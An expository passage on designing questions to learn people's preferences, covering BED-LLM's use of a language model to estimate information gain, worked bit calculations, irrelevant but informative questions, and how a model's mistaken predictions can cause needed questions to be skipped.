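*BED-LLM*, from 2025, relies more heavily on the language model. The model generates several questions, and the program estimates the information gain of each from the model's predictions of how different people would answer. The method did much better than just prompting a language model to write good questions, both in Twenty Questions and in learning people's preferences.

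Suppose a person might have any of eight equally likely sets of tastes. A yes-or-no question that divides the sets into four and four gives 1 bit of information, while one that separates one set from the other seven gives 0.54 bits on average. An open question such as "What did you last enjoy reading, and why?" can give 3 bits, three times the maximum for a comparison, if each set of tastes would lead to a recognisably different answer.

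An informative question can still be irrelevant, as with the coffee robot's laptop. If a news site publishes only short articles, learning that a reader prefers long ones won't change what it recommends. Handa and colleagues and *BED-LLM* both choose questions by information gain, so the designer has to define the unknown preferences in a way that leaves out such differences. A program could instead score each proposed question by expected agreement, with f comparing the recommendations two sets of tastes would produce.

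A program that relies on a language model to predict people's answers can skip questions it should ask. If the model wrongly predicts that everyone who likes science also likes long articles, the program will use an answer about science to infer a preference about length. It then won't ask about length, even when length affects the recommendation.
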